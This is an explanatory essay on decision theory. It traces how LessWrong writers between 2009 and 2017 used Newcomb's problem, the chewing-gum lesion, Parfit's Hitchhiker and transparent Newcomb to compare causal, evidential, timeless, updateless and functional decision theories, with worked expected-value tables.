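# Parfit's Hitchhiker, the Transparent Newcomb Problem and the Smoking Lesion on LessWrong, 2009 to 2017

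## The decision theories and the problems they were built to solve

Parfit's Hitchhiker, the transparent Newcomb problem and the smoking lesion are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. All three are older than LessWrong, the discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, started in February 2009, but they became a working set of test cases there. Several contributors thought that both leading academic theories gave wrong answers to simple problems, and between 2009 and 2017 they proposed replacements and tested them on cases like these.

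A decision theory here is a rule for choosing an act based on a description of a situation. The description lists the available acts, the possible outcomes of each, how much the agent values each outcome, and how probable each one is. Under all the theories below, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

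A thought experiment tests a decision rule by stipulating everything else about the situation. We work out which act the rule recommends, then ask whether people who act that way end up better or worse off than people who don't. A bad result doesn't automatically refute the rule, because a defender can answer that the stipulations are inconsistent or that the case rewards people for being irrational.

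### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that divided decision theorists, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Yudkowsky (2010) describes it this way in *Timeless Decision Theory*. A predictor offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). The predictor put the million in box B if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both. The predictor has already left, so nothing you do now can change the contents. You have watched it play a thousand such games, and it predicted correctly every time.

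Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act you would most like to learn you had chosen. An EDT agent weighs each outcome by its ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome | act). Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 999 times in 1,000. One-boxing is worth 0.999 × $1,000,000 = $999,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $2,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

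Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose physical effects are best in expectation. It uses probabilities of the form P(outcome | do(act)), where "do" means that you imagine setting the act directly, cut off from its normal causes. Everything upstream of the act stays as it was, including the contents of box B. If q is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. So a CDT agent takes both boxes and, given this predictor, almost always leaves with $1,000.

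Defenders of CDT know that one-boxers leave richer, but they reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, much as it might have chosen to reward people who believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers that the goal in Newcomb's problem is to leave with the most money, and that a theory of rational choice that reliably fails at this defeats its own purpose. Much of the later argument on LessWrong depends on whether one accepts that standard. In his earlier post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) restricts it to problems where the payoff depends only on what sort of decision you make, and not on anything else about the algorithm that produced it. This excludes, for example, a problem that awards a prize for running CDT whatever you then choose.

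### The chewing-gum problem

EDT looks like the right theory if we consider only Newcomb's problem. The usual argument against it uses a problem in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky replaces smoking with chewing gum because readers know that smoking does cause cancer and have trouble setting that aside.

In his version, one study finds that 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't chew. A second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks the deaths down by gene:

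| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

In both rows the chewers do better. Gum protects against abscesses; the gene causes them, and also makes people chew.

The two studies can't both be right, because no mixture of 89% and 8% can equal 90%, and no mixture of 99% and 11% can equal 10%. The argument still works, because it only needs the table and a strong link between the gene and chewing, but a worked example needs its own numbers. Suppose half the population carries the gene, and 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers chew. Then 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers are carriers.

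An EDT agent compares her chance of dying conditional on each act. Given that she chews, it is 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%. Given that she abstains, it is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%. She therefore abstains, giving up a treatment that would help her whether or not she has the gene. A CDT agent keeps the probability of the gene at 50% whichever act he considers, so he calculates a 48.5% chance of dying if he chews and 55% if he abstains. He chews, which seems plainly right.

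The EDT agent *seems* to abstain, but according to the "tickle defence", which Yudkowsky credits to Eells, she may as well chew. An agent who notices her own urge to chew has already learnt what there is to learn about her genes, so chewing gives her no further bad news. But Eells went on to argue that the same reasoning, developed further, leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the defence may undo EDT's success there.

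### Why the two problems differ

In both problems, one act is better whatever the hidden fact is, but choosing it is a bad sign about that fact. Nozick asked one-boxers what difference between the two problems justified treating them differently, and many two-boxers have answered that there isn't one.

Yudkowsky identifies a difference between Newcomb's Problem and the chewing-gum problem that a CDT agent has to acknowledge by his own standards. If a CDT agent could make an irrevocable resolution before the predictor examined him, he would resolve to take only box B, because the resolution would physically cause the predictor to put the million there. He would have no reason to resolve in advance never to chew gum, since no resolution would alter his genes.

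A CDT theorist can reasonably reply that resolving early and choosing late are different acts, and only the first affects the predictor, so the agent hasn't really changed her mind. Yudkowsky responds that the predictor foresees spontaneous one-boxers just as well as resolute ones, and both get the million. He thinks that if the outcome is the same whenever the agent decides, a theory on which the timing matters is inconsistent over time. He admits that this only thinly conceals the original disagreement, because a CDT theorist cares whether the agent brought about the million, not just whether she got it. That seems a fair assessment. The argument shows that the two problems have different structures, but it doesn't prove that an agent should one-box on the spot.

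EDT has the opposite problem, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give half their subjects a soda that creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half a soda that creates one for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Of the people who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda. At the freezer, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. If she is asked to commit before drinking, her choice is not yet evidence about which soda she will get, so she values them at $500,000 and $501,000 and commits to vanilla.

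Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's Problem. Three one-boxed and chose vanilla, while the fourth two-boxed and also chose vanilla. The sample was small, but most of the group combined one-boxing with vanilla, which neither EDT nor CDT does, and Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would.

### Timeless decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT) starts from causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In these diagrams, if neither of two events causes the other and you know everything upstream of both, learning about one should give you no further information about the other.

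Yudkowsky's counterexample uses two pocket calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to compute 678 × 987. You have inspected every transistor in each. You haven't worked out the answer, but you know it is either 669186 or 669168, and you give each a probability of 50%. By the rule, the two screens should now be independent, so there should be a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669186 while the one on Neptune shows 669168. But you should expect the screens to match, since once you see one you know what the other shows.

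He repairs the diagram by adding a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents your ignorance of what a known calculation will come to, not a physical effect of numbers on transistors. It belongs in the diagram because this ignorance behaves just like ignorance of a common cause.

The next step is to treat a decision as the result of a calculation too. If an agent's mind can be copied exactly, like a program, the predictor can copy him at 7 a.m., run the copy through the choice, and fill box B according to what the copy does. The original chooses at 8 a.m. The agent and his copy run the same computation, as the two calculators do, so the diagram gets a node for the output of that computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to the agent's. The contents of box B are downstream of the copy's choice.

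A TDT agent then sets the shared node to each possible output in turn and calculates the expected utility of everything downstream. If the node is set to "one box", the copy one-boxes, box B is full, and the agent collects $1,000,000. If it is set to "both boxes", the copy two-boxes and the agent collects $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box. A CDT agent varies only his own physical act, which is downstream of that node, and leaves the copy's choice unchanged. He is therefore imagining a world in which one computation gives two different answers, which Yudkowsky regards as the basic mistake.

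In the gum problem, no arrow runs from the agent's computation to the gene. Setting the output to "chew" or "abstain" leaves the chance of carrying the gene at 50%, so the TDT agent gets the same figures as the CDT agent, 48.5% for chewing and 55% for abstaining, and chews. If everyone reasoned well, everyone who had read the studies would chew and the correlation would vanish. To keep the case coherent, Yudkowsky stipulates that people without the gene are naive EDT agents and that carriers run some other procedure. Someone who imagines abstaining while the other carriers who run her procedure keep chewing is again imagining one computation with two outputs.

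The 2009 post summarizes all this as an instruction to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". Yudkowsky acknowledged in the post that he had no general method for drawing diagrams containing computations that resemble, or reason about, one another. When a predictor is accurate but not an exact copy of the agent, the 2010 paper just draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, a step it acknowledges is somewhat ad hoc.

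### Updateless decision theory

TDT was still unpublished in August 2009 when Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, lost patience and wrote up an alternative. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all your memories and sensory data, and you must decide what output, Y, to return.

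Dai's agent cares about how a certain set of programs run. The physical universe can count as one of them, a very large program with S somewhere inside it. Returning Y on input X affects every program that calls S with that input, and also every program that contains something logically equivalent to S, such as a predictor's model of it. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. The expected utility of output Y, given input X, is

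EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where E ranges over the possible joint histories of all the programs, U(E) is how much the agent values such a history, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the agent answered X with Y. The agent returns the Y with the highest total. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves it as a black box, which is a large thing to leave out: nearly everything difficult about predicting and being predicted is inside it.

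Dai's theory is updateless because its agent keeps every program at its original weight after observing X, and uses X only to find the places where its answer matters. An ordinary agent would discard the possibilities that X rules out and rescale the rest.

Counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov had posted on the forum that March, shows the difference this makes. A reliable predictor, whom LessWrong writers usually call Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking you for the money.

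Dai writes this as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and Omega asks for it if the coin lands heads. If the agent's policy is to pay when asked, it ends with $0 after heads and, provided Omega predicts correctly, $10,100 after tails, for an expected value of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because it reasons that the $10,000 is gone and $100 is better than nothing.

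CDT and EDT agents both refuse at this point, according to LessWrong's wiki entry on the theory. An EDT agent would have agreed to pay if asked any time before she saw the coin. A CDT agent would have agreed only if asked before Omega scanned him, because after the scan his decision can no longer affect the prediction. TDT had no settled answer, and Yudkowsky acknowledged in his August post that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of its open problems. Whether paying is right remains contentious, since the agent who pays knows that she will get nothing for it.

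In February 2010 Dai found a fault in his own rule. The rule picks the best answer only for the input it receives, but that answer sometimes depends on how the agent would answer a different input. The wiki entry gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to its other self choosing $10, and sees no link between the two choices. Then choosing $10 is worth $10 × p and choosing $20 is worth $20 × (1 − p), so the agent chooses $10 once p exceeds two thirds. Its other self can reason in the same way, so that both choose $10.

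Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, chooses a policy before it considers its input. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an answer to each possible input. The agent calculates the expected utility of every policy, selects the best one, and then gives the answer that policy assigns to the input it received. In the coin example it always gets $20. The drawback is the amount of computation required, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible inputs. With two possible answers and ten possible inputs, there are already 1,024 policies.

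### From the 2009 threads to functional decision theory

LessWrong's writers were building on Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which appeared in May 2006 and contains a version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. According to Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov posted counterfactual mugging on March 19, 2009, and Dai posted his new theory on August 13. Yudkowsky's outline of TDT followed within a week, and Drescher replied in the comments with his own proposal. Dai's correction and Yudkowsky's full paper both date from 2010. Two works from 2017 returned to the old cases. Abram Demski's post "Smoking Lesion Steelman" tries to build a sound version of the smoking problem, and a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sets out functional decision theory (FDT).

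Under FDT, the successor to TDT, an agent should choose the output of its decision function that leads to the best outcome. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that the agent considers, for each act, what would happen if FDT recommended that act to it and to every other agent who follows the theory, even though FDT may actually recommend something else.

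## Parfit's Hitchhiker: paying after the rescue

CDT agents do badly in Newcomb's problem, EDT agents at least seem to do badly in the chewing-gum problem, and both kinds of agent die in Parfit's Hitchhiker.

Yudkowsky posted the problem on LessWrong in 2009. You are in the desert, nearly out of water, when Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is extremely good at reading faces, drives up. Both of you are perfectly selfish and perfectly rational. He will take you to town if he gains by it, so he asks whether you will give him $100 from a cash machine when you arrive. You would like to say yes and mean it, but you know that you will have nothing to gain by paying once you reach town. You say yes, he sees that you are lying, and he drives off.

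The philosopher Derek Parfit had told a gentler version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, payable on arrival. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he expects to be worse for himself, so the driver doesn't believe he will pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put numbers on the problem. The fare is $1,000, dying costs the hitchhiker the equivalent of $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy but can't enforce the deal. If we count death as $0, and assume that the driver is equally good at recognizing honest people, the two kinds of hitchhiker can expect the following:

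| | Chance of a ride | Value if the driver takes her | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay in town | 99% | $999,000 | $989,010 |
| Would refuse in town | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The driver doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If he is right with probability p, the payer does better when p × $999,000 is more than (1 − p) × $1,000,000, that is, when p is above about 50.03%. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a driver who is right only 70% of the time, counting death as a loss of $1,000,000 and a free ride as $0. A refuser then expects to lose $700,000. On the same assumptions, a payer expects to lose $300,700.

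### Why CDT and EDT agents refuse

Suppose a CDT agent has somehow reached town. Nothing he does at the cash machine can undo the ride, so he compares $999,000 if he pays with $1,000,000 if he doesn't, and keeps the money.

An EDT agent gets the same two figures by different reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box because doing so is evidence that the box she can't see into contains the money. Here she can already see that she is in town, so having paid is evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer.

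Both agents can work this out while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. Both would bind themselves to pay if they could. Yudkowsky didn't think this willingness to precommit adequately defended either theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he called the need for precommitment "an expensive retreat to second-best".

Yudkowsky stipulates that the hitchhiker is strictly selfish and that there are no knock-on effects. This rules out a signed contract, which one commenter on the 2009 post suggested, and concern for her reputation. He has to exclude both because either would give a CDT agent an ordinary reason to pay.

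### Whether a TDT agent pays

Yudkowsky's 2009 post lists the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT already solves, and counterfactual mugging among those it doesn't. Counterfactual mugging is difficult because the agent already knows how the coin landed. But the hitchhiker at the cash machine also already knows that the driver rescued her, so it is puzzling at first that she can still reason, "If I refused, he would have left me in the desert."

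Yudkowsky explained this a month later in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). When a TDT agent considers a different output for her computation, she recomputes what its consequences would have been, even those she already knows about. The rescue is one of those consequences, so when she considers refusing, she imagines a history in which the driver leaves her to die. The coin in counterfactual mugging isn't a consequence of her output, so it stays as she saw it, and paying can't win her the prize.

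This requires the rescue to depend on her choice in town, which she makes hours later. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a later page on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to write, explains how it does. The output of her algorithm determines both whether she pays and what she believes in the desert about whether she will pay, and she can't keep that belief from showing on her face. In effect, the hitchhiker predicts her own choice, and the driver reads the prediction from her face. According to Arbital, a TDT agent therefore pays "even without the updateless feature".

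One commenter on the forum objected that a TDT agent does update on having reached town, and that paying can then only lose her money. This seems to misread Yudkowsky's rule, under which she recomputes whether the driver rescues her. But the objection is stronger when the driver can make mistakes.

The rescue is then evidence about whether the driver read her correctly, and the instruction to recompute leaves open whether she should keep that evidence. If she starts out fairly sure that she will refuse, her being in town suggests that he misread her. When she holds the misreading fixed and imagines being a payer, he takes her for a liar and drives away, so refusing looks far better. If she starts out sure that she will pay, paying looks better by the same method. To get Yudkowsky's answer from either starting point, she has to put aside what she learned about the driver from the rescue and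 go back to the original 99%, which is already a step towards not updating.

A perfect driver removes this difficulty but creates another, because no one who would refuse to pay ever reaches town. The hitchhiker is then deciding whether to pay in a situation that can't arise if she refuses. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, someone who refuses does meet Omega and keeps her $100. With a driver who is right 99% of the time, one refuser in a hundred gets a ride, so the question of whether to pay at the cash machine makes sense for both payers and refusers.

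A UDT agent avoids all of this because she still uses her original probabilities, which include the chance that the driver leaves her behind. She therefore doesn't have to ask what would have happened to a rescue she has already seen. She compares $989,010 with $10,000, as she would have in the desert, and pays.

### EDT with a policy

UDT differs from EDT in several ways, but choosing a policy in advance and following it is enough to save the hitchhiker. Suppose an EDT agent chooses her policy before the driver looks at her. Learning that her policy is to pay would be excellent news, since 99% of people with that policy get a ride. Still reasoning evidentially, she compares the same $989,010 and $10,000, and if she then follows her policy, she pays.

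*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the general point that every theory that updates has an updateless counterpart, which recommends whatever the agent's past self would have agreed to commit to. This works for CDT too, provided the agent settles his policy before anyone examines him, because the policy then causes the expression on his face. If the driver had judged him from a film made last week, a policy chosen today would come too late to affect the film, though an EDT agent would still regard it as good news.

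*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two changes that an agent must make in order to act as she would ideally have precommitted to act. She must choose a decision rule instead of a single act, and she must stop conditioning on what she has observed. The first change isn't enough by itself, because an EDT agent who chose a rule at the cash machine, while still taking the rescue as given, would choose a rule of refusing to pay. So the hitchhiker's problem is mainly a test of whether an agent updates on her observations, and it gives us little reason to prefer either causal or evidential reasoning to the other.

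### Good dispositions and rational acts

People who would pay do better than people who wouldn't. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, posted on LessWrong in August 2010, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that this doesn't make it rational to pay. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating a disposition with a choice. He considers Rachel, who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Irene, who takes one and gets the million. He argues that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. She wishes she had had Irene's disposition when the predictor made its forecast, so that she could then take both boxes. The hitchhiker's equivalent wish is to be honest while Ekman is looking and selfish at the cash machine.

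The philosopher David Gauthier held the opposing view. People will often make mutually beneficial agreements with you only if you are disposed to keep them, so you benefit from having that disposition. Gauthier concluded that it is also rational to act on it, even when breaking the agreement would leave you better off.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies with a case he calls Your Fatal Threat. You and I are on a desert island, and neither of us can deceive the other. You turn yourself into someone who always carries out threats, and you try to make me your slave by threatening to explode a bomb. My only way to stay free is to turn myself into someone who always ignores threats. This disposition is good for me, since you can see that threatening me is now pointless. But if you threaten me anyway, perhaps by mistake, and I act on my disposition, the bomb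 kills us both. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition but would be irrational to act on it. Chappell uses a variation of this story. Gauthier later narrowed his theory to cover assurances but not threats.

Defenders of TDT and UDT can answer that what Rachel wants isn't available. Someone who looks honest in the desert and then keeps the money was a refuser all along, and 99 times in 100 the driver can tell from her face. One commenter on the forum brought up *Quantum Leap*, a television series whose hero's mind jumps into other people's bodies. CDT is right for a visitor like that, who arrives in your head unforeseen after the driver has decided. But the person at the cash machine is the same person whose face the driver read.

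I don't think this fully answers Parfit, because his case concerns someone whose disposition has already failed. A UDT agent who had thought a mistaken threat unlikely enough would have to ignore it and die, and most people will find that hard to accept. The hitchhiker is a much easier case for Gauthier's side, because her disposition has saved her life and acting on it costs $1,000. Still, the two cases have the same form, and anyone who argues that she should pay because paying was the best policy needs to address the bomb as well.

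### Promises and natural selection

Most people feel that they ought to pay the driver, and a LessWrong post from later that August, *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010), tries to explain why. In its version, Omega finds you dying and rescues you only if it predicts that you will give it one cent afterwards. You and Omega never speak. Omega's predictions are never wrong, so everyone it rescues pays.

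The post uses "Parfitian filter" to mean a situation that lets through only such minds, and proposes that natural selection is one. Parents without a strong built-in desire to care for their children left fewer descendants, so most minds that exist today have that desire. Such a mind can recognize that an act brings it no future benefit and still do it, because the act feels like "something we should do".

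The survivor who pays may value Omega's having the cent, or she may value only her own welfare but have the kind of decision theory that gets people rescued. According to the post, both descriptions predict the same behaviour, but the second is preferable because it doesn't require her to care about Omega.

A commenter with the username Perplexed thought that neither was needed. Perplexed's view was that natural selection changed our values rather than our decision theory. It made us bad at lying, good at spotting liars, and averse to breaking promises. The hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver sees that she probably means it, and she pays because breaking her word would feel worse than losing the money. If breaking her word felt as bad as losing $1,500, she would compare $999,000 for paying with $998,500 for refusing, and an agent following any of the theories would pay.

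This seems to me the better of the two as an account of why real people pay, and it doesn't need an omniscient being. It has trouble explaining payment in the one-cent version, where nobody has promised anything, though gratitude might explain it. But it can't settle which decision theory is right, because it changes what the hitchhiker wants, and Yudkowsky asked what a purely selfish agent should do.

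The evolutionary argument also has a weakness by TDT's own standards. Your genes affect how you treat your children, and your ancestors' genes affected whether they left descendants. This looks more like the gene in the chewing-gum problem than like a predictor, because natural selection doesn't involve predicting your decision. It would be a true hitchhiker case only if you and your ancestors ran the same computation when deciding whether to care for a child.

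### Keeping faith with a past self

A more recent proposal recommends paying while accepting Chappell and Parfit's use of the word "rational". It treats LessWrong's theories as accounts of commitment rather than rivals to CDT and EDT. You make a single commitment, as early as you can, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. The hitchhiker then pays out of loyalty to her past self, knowing she would be $1,000 richer if she walked away. She needn't believe that her choice affects the past.

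The philosopher Edward McClennen had suggested something similar in 1990 under the name "resolute choice". As *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains, a resolute person treats her present and future selves as partners who can cooperate. The usual alternative is to predict what your future selves will do and plan around them, as if they were opponents in a game. The CDT hitchhiker does this, but no plan of his can change what he will do in town, so he stays in the desert. The main concern the paper raises about resolute choice is whether people are psychologically capable of it.

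If the commitment binds the hitchhiker completely, it turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything, as Schwarz says of committing to one-box. If it leaves her free, she needs a reason to honour it at the cash machine, and a selfish agent who accepts CDT or EDT has none. A TDT agent has a reason to pay whether or not she planned ahead. Yudkowsky's hitchhiker pays even if she learns only in town that the driver was predicting her.

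## The transparent Newcomb problem: one-boxing when the money is visible

The transparent Newcomb problem, which Drescher introduced in *Good and Real*, gives the agent much the same choice as the hitchhiker has in town, but without a promise to keep or a rescuer to feel grateful to. As in Newcomb's problem, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing, but here the agent can see into both. The predictor filled box B if and only if it predicted that she would take box B alone on seeing it full. The question is whether she should leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that box B is full.

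The most common view, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, is that she should take both boxes. CDT and EDT agents would do so, although an EDT agent takes only one when box B is opaque. Anyone who still wants to take one box here therefore needs a reason other than EDT.

### What the predictor predicts

In the LessWrong thread on Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, one commenter argued that the problem is ill-defined. Suppose an agent plans to take one box if box B is full and both if it is empty. A predictor that forecasts her actual choice will be right whether it fills the box or leaves it empty. If she instead plans to take both boxes when box B is full and one when it is empty, the predictor will be wrong whatever it does.

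Drescher replied that his predictor instead simulates the agent in front of a full box B, and fills the real one if the simulated agent takes only that box. The agent's plan for an empty box does not affect the prediction. If the predictor leaves box B empty for someone who would have one-boxed on seeing it full, it has made a mistake, even if that person then takes both boxes.

As *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out, being able to see the money gives the agent four policies instead of two. With a perfect predictor, they pay the following amounts:

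| Policy | Drescher's rule | Predicting her actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| One box, whatever she sees | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box if B is full, both if it is empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both boxes if B is full, one if it is empty | $0 | No correct prediction exists |
| Both boxes, whatever she sees | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Drescher's rule always determines whether box B is filled, and it gives the agent no reason to refuse the $1,000 when box B is empty. If the predictor instead forecasts her actual choice, she may have a reason to refuse it. If she would take only box B even when it is empty, a perfect predictor has to fill it, because leaving it empty would make the prediction wrong. If she would take only box B when it is full but would take the $1,000 when it is empty, the predictor would be right whether or not it filled the box.

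*Good and Real* also contains a more complicated version with two simulations. Drescher argues that an agent who finds box B empty in this version should still give up the $1,000, for the sake of the million she would have received if a random event had gone the other way. He later compared this to Nesov's counterfactual mugging, which he thought made the point more cleanly.

### How an FDT agent uses what she sees

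CDT and EDT agents treat the sight of a full box as ordinary evidence. They rule out every possibility in which box B is empty, then compare $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one. A good predictor can foresee that they will take both, so these agents almost always find box B empty.

An FDT agent models her decision function as having two separate outputs, one for the input "full" and one for the input "empty". The prediction depends on her output for "full", and it determines which of the two outputs she will act on. She doesn't discard the observation that the box is full, but she learns from it only that she is now choosing her output for "full". She then works out what would follow from each possible value of that output, using the probabilities she had before she looked.

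Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and she would take both boxes if she found box B empty:

| Output on seeing B full | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | B full: $1,000,000 | B empty: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Both boxes | B empty: $1,000 | B full: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Suppose she is unsure what she would do if the box were empty, and let q be the probability that she would take both boxes. One-boxing when the box is full then has an expected value of $990,000 + $10q, and two-boxing has an expected value of $10,010 + $990q. One-boxing is worth at least $979,010 more for any q, so she takes one box.

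Oddly, when an FDT agent sees a full box, she evaluates taking both boxes by mostly considering situations in which she sees an empty one. But this method does settle whether being in town should change the hitchhiker's estimate of the driver's accuracy, which TDT left open. An FDT agent always uses the original 99%, as a UDT agent would.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* looks for a way to get the million without a new decision theory, and favours a solution based on the agent's uncertainty about who she is. Drescher's predictor simulates the agent seeing a full box, so an agent who sees one may be unable to tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box physically causes the predictor to fill the real box, so even a CDT agent has a reason to do it. If she cares only about how much money the real agent gets, one-boxing gains at least $999,000 if she is the simulation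 and loses $1,000 if she isn't, so she should one-box if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is above 0.1%. This is a good argument for one-boxing with Drescher's predictor, but it doesn't help with a predictor that works from a psychological profile, because then there is no simulation that the agent might be.

### A digit of pi

An FDT or TDT agent needs to know what else would be different if her output were different. Drescher used the transparent boxes in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) to show how hard this is to define.

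His predictor has a second device, which checks whether some remote digit of pi is zero. The agent knows the digit's position but can't calculate its value, so she gives it a 10% probability of being zero. The predictor fills box B if exactly one of two things is true: she would take one box on seeing it full, or the digit is zero. Once she sees that the box is full, she can infer that the digit isn't zero if she takes one box, and that it is zero if she takes both.

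Yudkowsky had told Drescher that one computation depends on another if supposing an output for the second lets you infer something new about the first. By that definition, the digit of pi depends on her choice. If someone has promised her $1,000,000,000 for a zero digit, then under TDT she should take both boxes to make the digit zero, which is absurd.

A UDT agent avoids the mistake by comparing policies before she sees anything. The digit has a 10% chance of being zero under every policy, so the promise adds $100,000,000 to the expected value of each and doesn't affect the comparison. Excluding the promise, and assuming she takes both boxes when box B is empty, the expected value is $900,100 if she one-boxes on a full box and $101,000 if she two-boxes.

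Yudkowsky accepted that this part of his theory was unfinished. He preferred to repair it by drawing the box as a joint effect of her choice and the digit of pi, so that imagining a different choice changes the box but not the digit. This would require treating mathematical facts that she learns by observation differently from those she learns by reasoning. Drescher doubted that the distinction could hold, because if a theorem-proving program reports that a conjecture is true, it is unclear whether she has learnt this by reasoning or by observation.

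The 2017 paper doesn't solve this either. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct diagram of what they call subjunctive dependence. Two things are related in this way when they compute the same function, so that a different output would show up in both. They say that working out how to construct such a diagram is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

Schwarz sees a more fundamental problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which he published in 2018 after reviewing the FDT paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it. He argues that if FDT in fact recommends one box, an agent who asks what would happen if it recommended two is supposing something mathematically impossible. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended both boxes,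 box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and that an FDT agent only needs to reason about how a predictor would respond to her. This makes it plausible that a solution exists but doesn't provide one. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who would take both boxes, which is possible. This seems sufficient here, because Drescher's predictor considers only how she would respond to a full box.

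### Whether this is Parfit's Hitchhiker again

Yudkowsky and Soares call one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker. The driver provides something worth $1,000,000 if she predicts that the hitchhiker will give up $1,000 in town, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box if it predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after seeing that the box is full.

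This is right about the choice that follows the good outcome, but the bad outcomes differ. A hitchhiker whom the driver abandons has nothing left to decide, whereas an agent who finds box B empty can still take $1,000 from box A. If she takes it, every outcome is worth $1,000 more than its counterpart in Parfit's Hitchhiker. The expected values are therefore $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, instead of $989,010 for paying the driver and $10,000 for refusing. The difference between the two choices is the same in both problems, so the predictor still needs an accuracy of about 50.03% for one-boxing to have the higher expected value.

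The extra choice makes the predictor's rule ambiguous. A driver who leaves an honest hitchhiker to die has misjudged her, even though she never paid. We naturally assume the driver is predicting what the hitchhiker would do if she reached town. Under Drescher's rule, the predictor likewise predicts what the player would do if the box were full.

Some philosophers would pay the driver but also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because people vividly picture death in the desert in one case and the money in the other, and because refusing to pay the driver feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But that applies as much to the intuition in favour of paying as to the one in favour of two-boxing. If paying seems right because of gratitude, the transparent boxes may be the fairer test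 of what a selfish agent should do, since there is nobody to thank.

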